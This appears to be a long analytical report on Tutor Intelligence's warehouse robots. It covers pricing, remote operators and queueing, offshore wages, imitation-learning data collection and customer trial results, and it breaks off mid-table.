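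Paying by the pick protects the customer from a slow robot. Tutor has not published a price per pick, so this example assumes 3 cents a case. At that price, a robot hired at $14 an hour has to move 467 cases an hour, a little under 8 a minute, to be as cheap. A customer whose line sustains 12 a minute would pay less by the hour. The snack packer reaches 8 a minute only in its busiest hour, so it would probably pay less by the pick. Tutor can make the same calculation and may charge more per pick where it expects slow work.

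Tutor also has less incentive to speed up its robots when it bills by the hour instead of by the pick, because a faster robot finishes a job sooner and earns Tutor less for it. Customers can leave each month, though, which limits how far Tutor can neglect speed. Under per-pick billing, both Tutor and the customer gain when the robot gets faster.

Tutor claims that billing by the pick cuts costs by at least 20% on single-item orders, according to a June 2026 company profile by YesPress, which gives no baseline. If a person who costs $28 an hour picks 100 items an hour, each pick costs 28 cents, and a price 20% lower would be 22.4 cents. A robot that picked only 50 items an hour would still save as much per item, but the warehouse would need two robots, and room for both, to ship the same orders on time.

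## How remote operators keep the robots working

Tutor's fee of $14 to $18 an hour has to cover both the robot and its remote operators. If Cassie needs help for only a few minutes an hour, operators in Mexico or the Philippines probably add less than a dollar to the hourly cost. If it needs help every few minutes, American operators could cost half the fee. Tutor has not published how often its robots need help, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual cost.

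### What happens when a robot gets stuck

Suppose Cassie is unloading a pallet and reaches a box with a caved-in top. Its model has not encountered such a box before and cannot find a safe grip. The robot stops in what Gruenstein, speaking to Automated Warehouse, called "an error situation", and an alert goes to the operators on call. One of them looks through the robot's cameras, sees that one side of the box is still flat, and guides the gripper there. The model then resumes control and the robot moves on to the next box. Tutor stores the episode and later uses it to train the model.

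It is unclear how much of the movement the operator controls. Union Square Ventures writes that the person "takes control for a moment", while Tutor's *Robot Operator* job advert mentions "instructing robots via a web-based portal". Instructing a robot could mean clicking on a good spot and leaving the movement to the software.

Images and commands take time to travel between a robot and its remote operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the robotaxi company's typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its American support centers and 250 for those abroad. A half-second round trip would bother someone steering an arm by hand, but hardly someone clicking on a box.

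Remote operators can't sweep up a burst bag or fetch a missing pallet. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots during training. One took control of robots remotely, and the other walked the floor, called for takeovers and reset the objects by hand. At a customer's warehouse, the customer's staff do the floor job.

Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that customers don't much mind whether a robot is fully autonomous, as long as it keeps running without their help. For example, a hypothetical robot that handles 99% of boxes by itself but has no remote help would stop about five times an hour on a line of 8 boxes a minute. If a worker needed three minutes to walk over and free it each time, the line would lose 14 minutes an hour. If the robot instead failed on 3% of boxes but a remote operator freed it within 20 seconds each time, the line would lose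 five minutes an hour, and nobody in the building would have to leave their work.

As TrustList points out, the arrangement also makes the warehouse dependent on the supplier's staff for as long as the robots stay, so the contract should cover response times and access to the robots' data.

Union Square Ventures also claims that the time a robot takes to learn to handle something new without help shrinks to "minutes rather than months". An operator can free one robot in minutes, but with two weeks between software updates, the same kind of damaged box might keep stopping robots for days.

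### How many robots one operator can serve

The cost of help depends on how often a robot needs it, how long each call takes and what the operator is paid. Suppose a robot needs help three times an hour, for one minute each time. It then uses three minutes of an operator's hour. Operators also need slack for busy moments, so suppose they spend 70% of their time, or 42 minutes an hour, on calls. One operator can then serve 14 robots. If the operator costs $8 an hour, help costs $0.57 per robot per hour, or 3% to 4% of Cassie's price.

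The table varies the assumptions but keeps every call at one minute. The $2 and $30 columns roughly match what operators cost in Manila and Watertown, judging by the wages discussed below.

| Calls per robot-hour | Robots per operator | Cost per robot-hour at $2 | At $8 | At $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | $0.05 | $0.19 | $0.71 |
| 3 | 14 | $0.14 | $0.57 | $2.14 |
| 12 | 3.5 | $0.57 | $2.29 | $8.57 |

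If a robot needed help every five minutes, an American operator would cost more than half of a $14 hourly fee, while one in Manila would cost less than a dollar. Low wages abroad therefore let a company rent out robots that are not yet very reliable.

Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the standard formula, which adds the time a robot can be left alone to the time it takes to help it, then divides the total by the time it takes to help. The robot in the example runs for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, so its fan-out is 20. Keeping the operator only 70% busy lowers that to the 14 above.

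People often manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes experiments by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots tailed off at about eight per person in a simulated search task. One reason is that people watching many robots lose track of which one needs them most, a problem that Swamy, Reddy and colleagues address in *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) by training software to make that choice. Tutor's robots call for help themselves, which should solve most of this problem, but a robot won't call if it stacks a pallet badly and doesn't detect the mistake.

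Robots can also perform slightly worse when they share an operator. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared one person guiding four robots at once with the same person guiding them one at a time. Guiding four at once cut the person's time for twenty tasks from 100 minutes to at most 25, but the robots took a little longer to plan and succeeded less often.

More recent robots seem to need little help on tasks they have practised. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much time a person spent intervening while a single robot practised each of four tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time. Nobody ran ten robots together, though, and these averages do not show how often two robots would need help at once.

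Companies that already work this way report more machines per operator. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. The cars drive themselves and the agents only answer questions the cars send, so their job is lighter than freeing a stuck robot arm.

A closer comparison is Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores with help from operators in Manila. Each operator looks after 50 robots a shift, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Remote Filipino Workforce Rescue Famed Japanese Convenience Stores*. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes a Rest of World article, says about 60 workers monitor the robots and step in about 4% of the time.

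These figures conflict if the 4% is a share of each robot's working time, because 50 robots would then keep two operators constantly busy. The 4% is more likely a share of tasks. The staffing also suggests fewer than 50 robots per operator. Human Progress, which quotes the same article, reports round-the-clock monitoring and robots in more than 300 stores. Staffing one seat all week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, so 60 workers can fill about 14 seats, or one for every 21 stores or so. Some of the 60 may have other duties, such as training the robots' software.

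### How long a stuck robot waits

An operator who is helping one robot can't help another. If calls arrive at random and one operator answers them in turn, queueing theory gives the average wait:

mean wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average length of a call

Load is the share of time the operator is busy. With one-minute calls, the average wait is about 2.3 minutes at 70% load and 9 minutes at 90%. The wait rises so steeply because an operator who is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up after several calls arrive close together.

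Pooling the operators shortens the wait. When ten operators share a queue, a robot waits only if all ten are busy. The table uses the standard extension of the formula to several operators.

| Arrangement | Average wait at 70% load | Average wait at 90% load |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, working alone | 2.3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Ten operators, shared queue | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |

The pool serves the same number of robots per operator, so the shorter wait requires no extra operators. Research on self-driving cars uses the same reasoning. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) shows how a central team turns many separate queues into one, and *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) finds that the higher the required reliability, the more pooling reduces the number of supervisors needed. Pooling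 gives a large robot company an advantage over a small one, and over a warehouse that assigns one of its own workers to the job.

The simple formula overestimates the wait when one operator handles a small fleet, because it ignores the fact that a robot already waiting can't call again. If each of the 14 robots runs for an average of 20 minutes between calls, correcting for this lowers the estimated wait from 2.3 minutes to about 1.2. For 18 robots, which the simple formula puts at 90% load, the estimate falls from 9 minutes to about 2.1.

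The formula's estimate is too optimistic when calls have a common cause. A faulty software update could stop many robots on the same morning, and so could a large customer introducing a new style of packaging at all its sites. Pooling operators helps much less then, because they are all busy at once. The formula also leaves out the seconds an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar scene.

Waiting can cost the customer far more than it saves Tutor. In the pool of ten at $8 an hour, raising the load from 70% to 90% saves 13 cents per robot-hour but adds about 36 seconds to each call, or nearly two minutes an hour. If five workers at $28 an hour stand idle for that time, the customer loses about $4. Spare conveyor space for a few boxes would prevent most of that loss, but the example shows why the number of operators on duty matters to customers.

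To collect training data, it makes sense to keep the operator busy and let the robots wait. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a fleet sized so that a robot is always ready for the person, with an allowance for breaks. A customer's production line needs operators waiting for robots instead. Tutor does both kinds of work, and a busy training site would be a poor guide to how quickly its customers get help.

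Even short waits for human support can cancel out a robot's benefit. In a simulation of hospital deliveries, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) found that every robot fleet it tested delivered late more often than human porters alone. With two robots, the average wait for human support was just under two minutes, and the share of late deliveries rose by 0.37 percentage points. The researchers attributed the delays to human support and queues.

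### Where the operators are and what they earn

Tutor's remote workers are in the US, Mexico and the Philippines, according to Manufacturing Dive. Demaitre reported that in May 2026, 45 to 50 of them in Mexico and the Philippines were supervising the 100 Sonny robots at the training site. That is about one person for every two robots, or fewer on duty at once if they worked in shifts. But those robots were still being trained, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people Cassie needs. Tutor has not said how many people help the robots at customers' sites, or whether the same people do both jobs.

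Tutor has openly advertised pay only for its operators in Watertown, at $20 to $23 an hour with health insurance. Jobera (2024) lists the advert as posted in November 2024 and still online in June 2026. Besides freeing stuck robots, operators answer customers' support calls and report bugs. Shifts cover the whole day, including 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and everyone works at least one weekend day. The pay is slightly above the $19.35 median for Americans who move freight and stock by hand.

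Pay at other companies suggests what operators abroad earn. The Manila workers who help Telexistence's robots get $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot, or about $1.45 to $1.80 an hour for a 40-hour week. In 2022, Telexistence advertised for robot pilots at 1,450 yen an hour or more, SoraNews24 (2022) reported. That was about $11 at the time, at least six times the Manila rate. The Manila pay is ordinary by local standards, about the same as the 14,000 to 18,000 pesos a month that South China Morning Post's *Virtual cashier ‘zooming in’ from Philippines at New York City restaurant* reported for a cashier in the Philippines.

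Keywords Studios' undated advert for a *ROBOT PILOT* in Mexico offers 10,500 pesos a month before tax for monitoring robots on rotating shifts, with medical insurance after three months. That is about $3.40 an hour at 18 pesos to the dollar. The advert doesn't name the robot company, so the job may be unrelated to Tutor. Even with the cost of offices, managers and equipment added to wages, the $8 in the example looks high for either country.

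The work can be monotonous, especially when its purpose is to produce training data. In *Remote Robot Operator*, another advert for Mexico, Robotic Crew asks for people who are comfortable repeating one task for a whole session in a virtual-reality headset. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day having a robot pour the same cup of coffee. An American advert on Built In lists pay of $25 to $30 and targets for both the quality and quantity of the data. Rescuing robots in working warehouses is presumably more varied, though it involves night shifts and pressure to answer quickly.

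### Automated, or moved abroad?

One objection is that a robot with a remote operator partly moves a warehouse job to a country with cheaper labor. According to Human Progress, Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded the company that employs the Manila operators, told Rest of World that the robots allow physical labor to be offshored.

According to TrustList's summary, Gruenstein's answer is that the number of operators can grow more slowly than the number of robots as the models improve. For example, 250 robots that each call three times an hour need about 18 operators on duty. If the fleet quadruples to 1,000 robots and each calls only once an hour, it needs 24 operators, a third more.

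The share of the work that moves to remote operators depends on how much help the robots need. Tutor's first robot was fully remote-controlled, so all of the work moved. With a robot that needs three minutes of help an hour, about 5% of the job moves and most of the rest is automated. The objection is therefore strongest for new robots on hard tasks, which probably includes Sonny, and weakest for Cassie stacking ordinary boxes.

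Some evidence suggests that the need for help can fall quickly. In *ARMADA* (2025), researchers retrained a robot system on the occasions when people had stepped in. After two rounds, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an older method. But the experiments covered a limited set of tasks, while a growing company keeps adding products and sites. Some investors expect the need to last. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has backed Aktoria Robotics, founded in 2026, which rents out remote operators to robot makers from the US, India and Mexico, according to International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026).

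Tutor could settle the matter by publishing the number of operator-minutes per robot-hour at customers' sites every quarter. A count of calls is not enough, because calls could become rarer but longer. Tutor should leave out the training site and list new and established sites separately, since many new customers joining at once could raise the average even if every existing robot improved. A steady fall at established sites would show that Gruenstein is right about the models. If the figure stays level, Tutor will have to hire operators as fast as it builds robots.

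Other companies withhold this number too. All seven driverless-vehicle companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in early 2026 refused to say how often people step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tutor's customers are better placed to get an answer, because they can ask for the figure for their own robots before they renew.

The effect on the customer's own workers is less clear. BetterBody Foods' 36% saving means it pays less for stacking, but the company hasn't said whether anyone lost a job. A warehouse with high turnover can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. The workers who stay may have less lifting to do, or they may have to keep up with a faster line. In Fortune (2019), Beth Gutelius, an economic development researcher who had interviewed warehouse operators around the US, said that robots and AI software were adding work and pressure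 to the point of burnout. Fortune found at the time that robots had not replaced workers as feared, but those warehouses used older machines that left most of the handling to people. Cassie does the handling, so the jobs most at risk are those that consist almost entirely of stacking boxes.

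## How the company trains its robot models

Tutor trains its models mostly by having people steer robots through a job and getting a neural network to copy them. Research from 2026 gives good reason to think that more data makes robots better, provided the data is varied. It is much less clear whether competitors can collect equally good data for less money, or whether years of stacking boxes will help Sonny pick up a bag of fruit snacks.

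### Learning by copying people

Roboticists call the basic method imitation learning. Suppose a remote operator uses Sonny's gripper to move a bottle of hand lotion from a bin to a box. Ten times a second, software records the camera images, the angle of every joint, the gripper's position and the task instruction. Emily Spector, Tutor's head of business operations, gave a similar list in Watertown News' *Robotics Company Builds on Watertown’s History of Manufacturing in Former Mill Building* (2026) and added that robots might also need 3D data.

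A six-second pick produces 60 of these records, and each one becomes a small exercise. The network receives the images, joint angles and instruction from one moment and predicts the movement that comes next. Training software compares the prediction with what the operator did, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the difference smaller. In a simple version, the quantity to reduce is

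error = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)²

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that data recorded while a person operates the robot closely matches what the robot can do, because it comes from the same machine that will use it. But every hour of data takes a robot and a person, the operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful.

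A network that predicts single movements almost perfectly can still fail at the whole job. If the gripper ends up a centimeter too far to the left, where no operator ever put it, the next images look unlike the training data, so the next prediction is worse and the gripper drifts further off. If a pick takes 200 small movements, and each has a one in a thousand chance of starting such a drift, the chance of finishing without one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the robot would fail at almost one pick in five.

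More flawless demonstrations don't help much with this, because they only show what to do when everything is going well. Corrections help more, because when an operator takes over from a robot that has drifted, the recording starts in a position the model handles badly and shows how to recover. If training on corrections let the model recover from nine drifts in ten, the failure rate in the example would drop from 18% to 2%. ARMADA used this kind of retraining to reduce its robots' need for help.

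If an operator steps in only after the bottle has tipped over, though, the recording shows how to rescue a fallen bottle but not how to avoid knocking it over. The roboticist Taskin Padir told The Boston Globe that operators also can't cover everything that might go wrong, according to Hoodline's *Robot Army Punches In At Watertown Data Factory, Stirring Job Jitters* (2026).

Tutor trains Sonny on the robot's own attempts as well as on human demonstrations. TechFirst's *Watch 100 humanoid robots learn in public* describes a loop in which a person demonstrates a task, the robot tries it, and people mark which attempts worked. Training then favors the movements that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach that Gruenstein had grown jaded about before founding the company, but Sonny starts from a demonstration instead of from nothing.

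Scoring can improve a robot more than copying can, because a robot that copies its operators is unlikely to become much faster or more careful than they are. Physical Intelligence, which develops models for other firms' robots as well as for its own research, also uses learning from experience to overcome the limits of imitation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

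### Ti0 and the speed of demonstrations

Dotson reported that Tutor's first vision-language-action model, Ti0, has 4.5 billion parameters. That is a medium size. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a 2026 paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model with versions of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters.

Developers often build such models from two parts. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate "action expert", which produces the movements, to a network that could already interpret images and text. That network can already recognize a sponge, so the robot data mainly has to teach the model what to do with one. Ti0 probably has a similar design.

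Simplify also names a newer model, TI-0.1, whose number suggests it is a revision of Ti0. According to Olin College's *Built for Change*, Tutor has also written a technical report. That report would be a better basis for assessing the company's research than Cassie's results, because BetterBody Foods was using Cassie months before Tutor introduced Ti0 alongside Sonny.

Tutor prepares Ti0's training data with what it calls "velocity normalization". The company described this to Demaitre as a new method that aligns the speeds of demonstrations by different operators. For example, it would align the speeds of two people who each move a sponge 60 centimeters from a bin to a box at a steady speed.

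| | Fast operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the move | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Distance in each tenth of a second | 3 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Distance after adjusting both to 3 seconds | 2 cm | 2 cm |

Halfway through the move, the cameras show almost the same scene in both recordings, but the correct movement over the next tenth of a second is 3 centimeters in one and 1.5 in the other. A network that minimizes the average squared error would predict 2.25 centimeters, which matches neither recording. Many newer models can choose between plausible movements instead of averaging them, but they might then switch between fast and slow in the middle of a reach. Using software to adjust both recordings to the same duration removes the contradiction.

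The method has to preserve purposeful changes in speed. People slow down just before they touch something fragile, and a model that learned to move at a constant speed would crush things. Speeding up a slow recording can also produce a movement that fails in reality, because a bag that hung safely from the gripper at the slow operator's pace may swing loose at twice the speed. Tutor doesn't explain in its brief description how it deals with either problem, but with dozens of operators supplying the data, it would certainly have needed some way to handle their different speeds.

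### Data Factory 1

Data Factory 1, or DF1, is the room in Watertown where about 100 Sonny robots practise. It is part of a 35,000-square-foot headquarters that also contains a simulated warehouse, according to Hoodline. Each robot has four cameras, so the room has about 400 cameras in total. Kosowsky-Sachs told Manufacturing Dive that Tutor chose cameras and human supervisors over the latest sensors and wearable devices to save money, and that the iPhone had helped make cameras cheap.

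The arms are also simple, with six joints each, the fewest that let a gripper reach any position at any angle. Gruenstein told TechFirst that Tutor would add more complex hands only once the robots had learned all they could with the simple ones.

Spector told Watertown News that the site lets Tutor "be our own customer", which is useful when no real customer would put up with the robots. Besides packing snacks, they were trying to fold laundry when CBS News' *AI robots are learning to do simple human tasks* covered the site. The room is also used for experiments, and Gruenstein compares it to the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva. Tutor wants to find out whether enough scale will produce a generally capable industrial robot, which Koetsier notes nobody has managed yet.

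Few early results are available. The robots that visitors saw failing in April had been in place for no more than two months, and Gruenstein expected to need several more months before Tutor had enough data for industrial use. Demaitre wrote in May that the robots had already shown the value of the approach, but gave no success rate. Failures this early don't count against the method, but success rates by task and month would be far better evidence than visitors' impressions.

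Tutor told Demaitre that a rare fault that might take eight hours to notice on one robot becomes visible in five minutes at DF1. That is the average wait, since eight hours divided among DF1's 100 robots is 4.8 minutes. If a fault occurs at random about once every eight robot-hours, there is a 63% chance that at least one robot will show it within 4.8 minutes. Tutor would have to wait about 14 minutes for a 95% chance of seeing it.

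All 100 robots also have to run the same model on similar work, and somebody has to notice the fault. Some faults depend on how long a robot has been running. If a lens takes a shift to get dusty, 100 robots won't reveal the problem any sooner than one. Other faults depend on the site. For example, a box that only one customer uses may never turn up in Watertown.

Tutor also says it can correct faults 100 times faster, but that doesn't follow. After finding a fault, engineers have to collect examples, retrain the model and check that nothing else has become worse. Extra robots speed up the collecting and checking, but not the retraining.

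The widely repeated figure of 10,000 hours a week for DF1's output comes from Tutor's LinkedIn page, according to Hoodline, which presents it as what the site can produce. It works out to 100 hours per robot, or just over 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Robots can run that long, but the figure can't mean 10,000 hours of people demonstrating tasks. If the 45 to 50 remote operators whom Demaitre reported in May each worked 40 hours a week and steered one robot at a time, they could supply at most 2,000 hours.

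Unless Tutor has hired many more people, about four fifths of the recordings must show robots trying tasks by themselves. That matches Manufacturing Dive's description of robots that learn autonomously while people monitor and correct them. Tutor Intelligence's *Data Operations Lead* (2026), a job advert from March, mentions a team of more than 50 and "thousands of hours" of data a week, which is vaguer but easier to believe. The advert also rightly stresses quality, since 10,000 hours of robots failing to grip anything would be less useful than a few hundred hours of good corrections.

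### Do robots at work produce useful data?

Tutor hopes eventually to rely less on paid practice and more on its data flywheel, in which customers pay for the robots that collect the data. This works as a business only if data from customers' sites is useful, more data improves the models, skills carry over to new jobs and new robots, and competitors can't get equally good data for less.

Spector told Watertown News that live production data is "the best and most valuable data in the world". Unlike data from a practice room, it comes from real boxes, with dents and bad tape, under whatever lighting the factory has.

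Most of the recorded data is also repetitive. A Cassie working two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, on a line of 8 boxes a minute would move 1.9 million boxes, nearly all of them like thousands it had moved before. If it needed help three times an hour, for a minute each time, the year's recordings would include 200 hours of corrections. If the model improved until the robot needed help once an hour, they would include 67 hours. Each robot therefore adds less useful training data as the model improves, so Tutor needs new products and sites to keep the model improving at the same rate.

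Tutor's growth should make its training data more varied, because its robots now work in many more places. In November, the company said that it had twice as many robots working in almost four times as many facilities as a year earlier, according to an article from The Robot Report that Simplify reprints. The average facility therefore had about half as many robots as before.

The flywheel has hardly started for Sonny. Tutor wrote in a blog post quoted by Demaitre that it wanted to "bootstrap" one, and DF1 exists largely because there was no fleet of working Sonny robots to learn from. For now, investors pay for most of Sonny's training, whereas customers have been contributing to Cassie's for years.

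### Does more data make better robots?

Karl Pertsch, a researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, says in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the largest robot datasets used in research around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Pertsch helped organize Open X-Embodiment, for which 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours of data from 22 types of robot. By April 2026, the start-up Generalist had trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data, according to Hernández Dalas (2026) in *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*.

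*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* tests the effect of such growth. Its main dataset contains more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, with no robot present. An existing AI model labeled the recordings in about two weeks by describing what changed in each short segment. After training the model on these recordings, Xiaomi's researchers used more than 10,000 hours of data from several types of robot to teach it to control real robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

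As the researchers used more data and larger models in the first stage, the models predicted movements more accurately. The models that improved at that stage also succeeded more often when they later controlled real robots in unfamiliar places. The second result matters more because even a model that predicts accurately can make small errors that build up into a failed pick.

The model also learned new jobs quickly. With an average of less than ten hours of data per task, it succeeded 75% of the time across four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. The two models differ in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hours.

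A 75% success rate is also far too low for a warehouse. At 8 attempts a minute, the robot would fail 120 times an hour. Even at 99.9%, it would fail about once every two hours. Generalist acknowledged that some jobs require a success rate above 99%.

This part of Tutor's argument is broadly sound, but Xiaomi's data was varied as well as plentiful. According to the paper, data from remotely controlled robots tends to be highly redundant and to cover few tasks and settings. That criticism applies to DF1, where 100 robots of one type practise in a single room.

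The table shows how long DF1 would take to record as many hours as these projects, first at the advertised rate and then at the 2,000 hours a week that its operators could demonstrate.

| Dataset | Hours | At 10,000 hours a week | At 2,000 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | About 2,000 | 1.4 days | 1 week |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | Over 100,000 | 10 weeks | About a year |
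| Generalist's GEN-1 | 500,000 | About a year | Almost five years |

DF1 could match the big datasets in size, though not necessarily in variety, within about a year of running at full capacity. Its competitors will presumably keep collecting data in the meantime.

### From boxes to loose items

Union Square Ventures expects Tutor to run a family of robots on "a shared intelligence layer", so that each type benefits from the others' experience. Demaitre reported that Cassie and Sonny have the same basic arm hardware and sensors. This should make their recordings easier to combine.

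Their jobs have less in common. Cassie presses a suction gripper against the flat side of a box, while Sonny has to get two flexible fingers around a soft packet half buried under others. Cassie's data could plausibly help Sonny recognize products and avoid collisions, but it contains nothing about how hard to squeeze a bag of snacks.

Research elsewhere shows that skills can move between machines. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced that its π0.7 model had folded shirts with a new robot for which it had no shirt-folding data, according to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills*. Black and colleagues had already trained one model on several types of robot in 2024. Xiaomi needed over 10,000 hours of robot data to move skills from handheld grippers to robot arms. All three cases involve one kind of hand-like work on different hardware, which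 is easier than switching from lifting boxes with suction to picking up loose items with fingers.

Sonny's early performance doesn't suggest that it benefited much from Cassie's data. Tutor had been collecting data from customers' sites for at least two years when it set up DF1, and the new robots still fumbled sponges at first. This is weak evidence, because the robots had only just arrived and might have done even worse without the earlier data. When Demaitre asked whether the two product lines would converge, Kosowsky-Sachs didn't really answer, saying that the company was working on models for jobs the robots can do.

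Tutor could run a fairly simple experiment to find out whether Cassie's data improves Sonny's model. It would train one model for Sonny on all of its data and another on everything except Cassie's, then compare their success rates on items that neither had handled before. If the two did equally well, Tutor would in effect have two separate data flywheels, one for boxes and one for loose items, with far less data for the loose items.

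### Cheaper sources of data

Union Square Ventures argues that Tutor's data is hard to replicate. An exact copy would be hard to make, but competitors only need data that works as well, and several are trying to get it without a fleet of robots.

Simulation is potentially the cheapest source of training data. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and no one has to reset the objects between attempts. It can also create rare accidents on demand. The weakness is the sim-to-real gap, the subject of Gruenstein's thesis. Software can model a stiff cardboard box fairly well, but friction, crumpling plastic and a suction cup on wrinkled film are much harder. This difference suggests that simulation threatens Tutor's advantage more in Cassie's work than in Sonny's, although Cassie is the one with customers.

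Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse in December 2025 that physical data is very hard to collect but gives Tutor a major advantage, "at least at the moment". By November 2026, The Robot Report listed simulation as part of Tutor's training, along with real-world data and human operators. The company seems to treat simulation as a supplement, and its marketing can make its preference for physical data sound more absolute than it is.

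Video of people at work is another cheap source of training data. The data arm of the start-up microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working, according to Stanciuc's *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (2026). Such footage can cover more kinds of work in a week than DF1 could in a year. But it doesn't record joint angles or how hard someone is gripping, and a human hand moves differently from a two-fingered gripper, so the model has to infer what the robot should do.

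Handheld grippers like those in Xiaomi's project avoid some of this because they record the gripper's path directly. They may also be quicker to use. As an invented example, suppose a worker who costs $8 an hour can pick an item every 5 seconds with a handheld gripper, but only every 12 seconds when steering a robot. Suppose also that the robot costs $30,000 and records for 100 hours a week over three years, which adds about $2 an hour. Each demonstration then costs 1.1 cents with the handheld gripper and 3.3 cents with the robot. Even if the robot were free, each demonstration with it would cost 2.7 cents because the worker takes longer.

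Tutor's best argument for its approach is that customers pay for the robots that collect its data. If the $14 hourly fee for a Cassie covers the robot and its operators, the data it records adds no cost. Companies that pay people to film themselves don't have this advantage. But the advantage is limited to jobs that robots already do well enough to sell, so it helps Tutor collect data on handling boxes much more than on handling loose items.

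Competitors with more money can also outspend Tutor. Koetsier (2026), in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, writes that the humanoid robot maker Figure AI has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data, more than eight times what Tutor has ever raised. The article covers a start-up that is betting this much money isn't necessary. Sunday, which makes a household robot, describes its ACT-1 model as "Trained on Zero Robot Data". Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, reports that Skild AI says its S1 model can do in-context learning, which means adapting to examples supplied while the model is running, without retraining. If that works reliably on warehouse jobs, a large store of past demonstrations will be worth less.

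Some competitors may not need to train a model from scratch. Since 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let other companies upload their own data, adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots through a test service. A new palletizing company could start with one of these models, a few robots and a modest set of demonstrations. It would still lack Tutor's record of what goes wrong at customers' sites, such as a brand of cereal whose box lids come unglued in hot weather. Such knowledge matters most when a robot already works 99% of the time and has to reach 99.9%.

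## Testing the robots and writing the contract

At Tutor's published prices, a two-week, one-shift trial of a Cassie costs $1,120 to $1,440, plus the wiring and compressed air. That is cheap enough for most buyers to measure the robot's performance on their own line before relying on it. The published customer results for stacking boxes are encouraging, but they come from satisfied customers whom Tutor presented. No independent party seems to have published measurements of Tutor's robots.

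### What customers have reported

The fullest results come from Productiv, a logistics firm in Richmond, Virginia, that assembles 30 million kits a year, of 10 to 15 items each. Productiv judges a robot on SKU coverage (the share of products it can handle), placement accuracy, pack time and the time needed to program a new SKU. Productiv's chief financial officer, Paul Baker, told Demaitre in May 2026 that Tutor had met all four standards. Baker cited 99.9% quality, 350,000 kits that Tutor had helped ship, and a cut in programming time from five days to one.

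The article doesn't give the standards or any figures for SKU coverage or pack time. The 350,000 kits are just over 1% of Productiv's yearly output, so Tutor's robots were either doing a small part of the work or hadn't been doing it for long. Still, 350,000 kits are enough to closely measure a fault rate of one in a thousand, since about 350 would be faulty.

It is less clear what counted as a fault. If the 99.9% refers to single items, then 1% to 1.5% of the kits contained a mistake. Cassie moves boxes, so the figure more likely refers to boxes or kits, which would mean a lower error rate. Either way, the figure doesn't show whether quality improved, because Baker gave no error rate for the people who did the job before.

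Productiv was happy with Cassie, but the 15 or so other robots it tested on more dexterous work fell short of human performance. Manufacturing Dive does not say who made them. Baker said only that Productiv was working on dexterity with several groups, including Tutor.

Y International, a New Jersey company that exports groceries to the Middle East and India, handles about 5,000 SKUs every 45 days or so. In Packaging World's *AI-based RaaS Packaging Handles CPG Exporter's High-Changeover*, an undated article that the supplier wrote, the company's managers say they put off automation for years because most robot companies wanted them to buy the machines before finding out whether they worked. If the machines failed, said the regional manager, Scott Weber, "you pay out the nose". The company chose Tutor for its usage-based pricing. The article gives no speeds or error rates, and a line worker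 who looks after four robots says that people still do the packing.

Repeat orders are better evidence than praise. According to Dina, nearly a third of the organizations that received Tutor robots in the past year were existing customers adding more. That figure doesn't show how many customers, if any, returned their robots, which would be just as informative because customers are on monthly terms.

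Experienced buyers are strict about trials. GXO Logistics, which runs more than 970 sites, first asks whether a robot makes business sense and then tests whether it works and how fast it picks. "Very few get through the funnel," its chief automation officer, Adrian Stoch, said in Automated Warehouse's *GXO tests Dexterity robots and AI for depalletizing, labeling, and repalletizing*, an older article about another supplier. Gruenstein said in Supply Chain Now's *Anything is Possible* that companies spend millions on automation that fails, then decide that robots don't work.

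### What to measure

A buyer needs five figures, each measured over whole shifts. The table shows them for an invented eight-hour shift at the snack packer from the earlier examples.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
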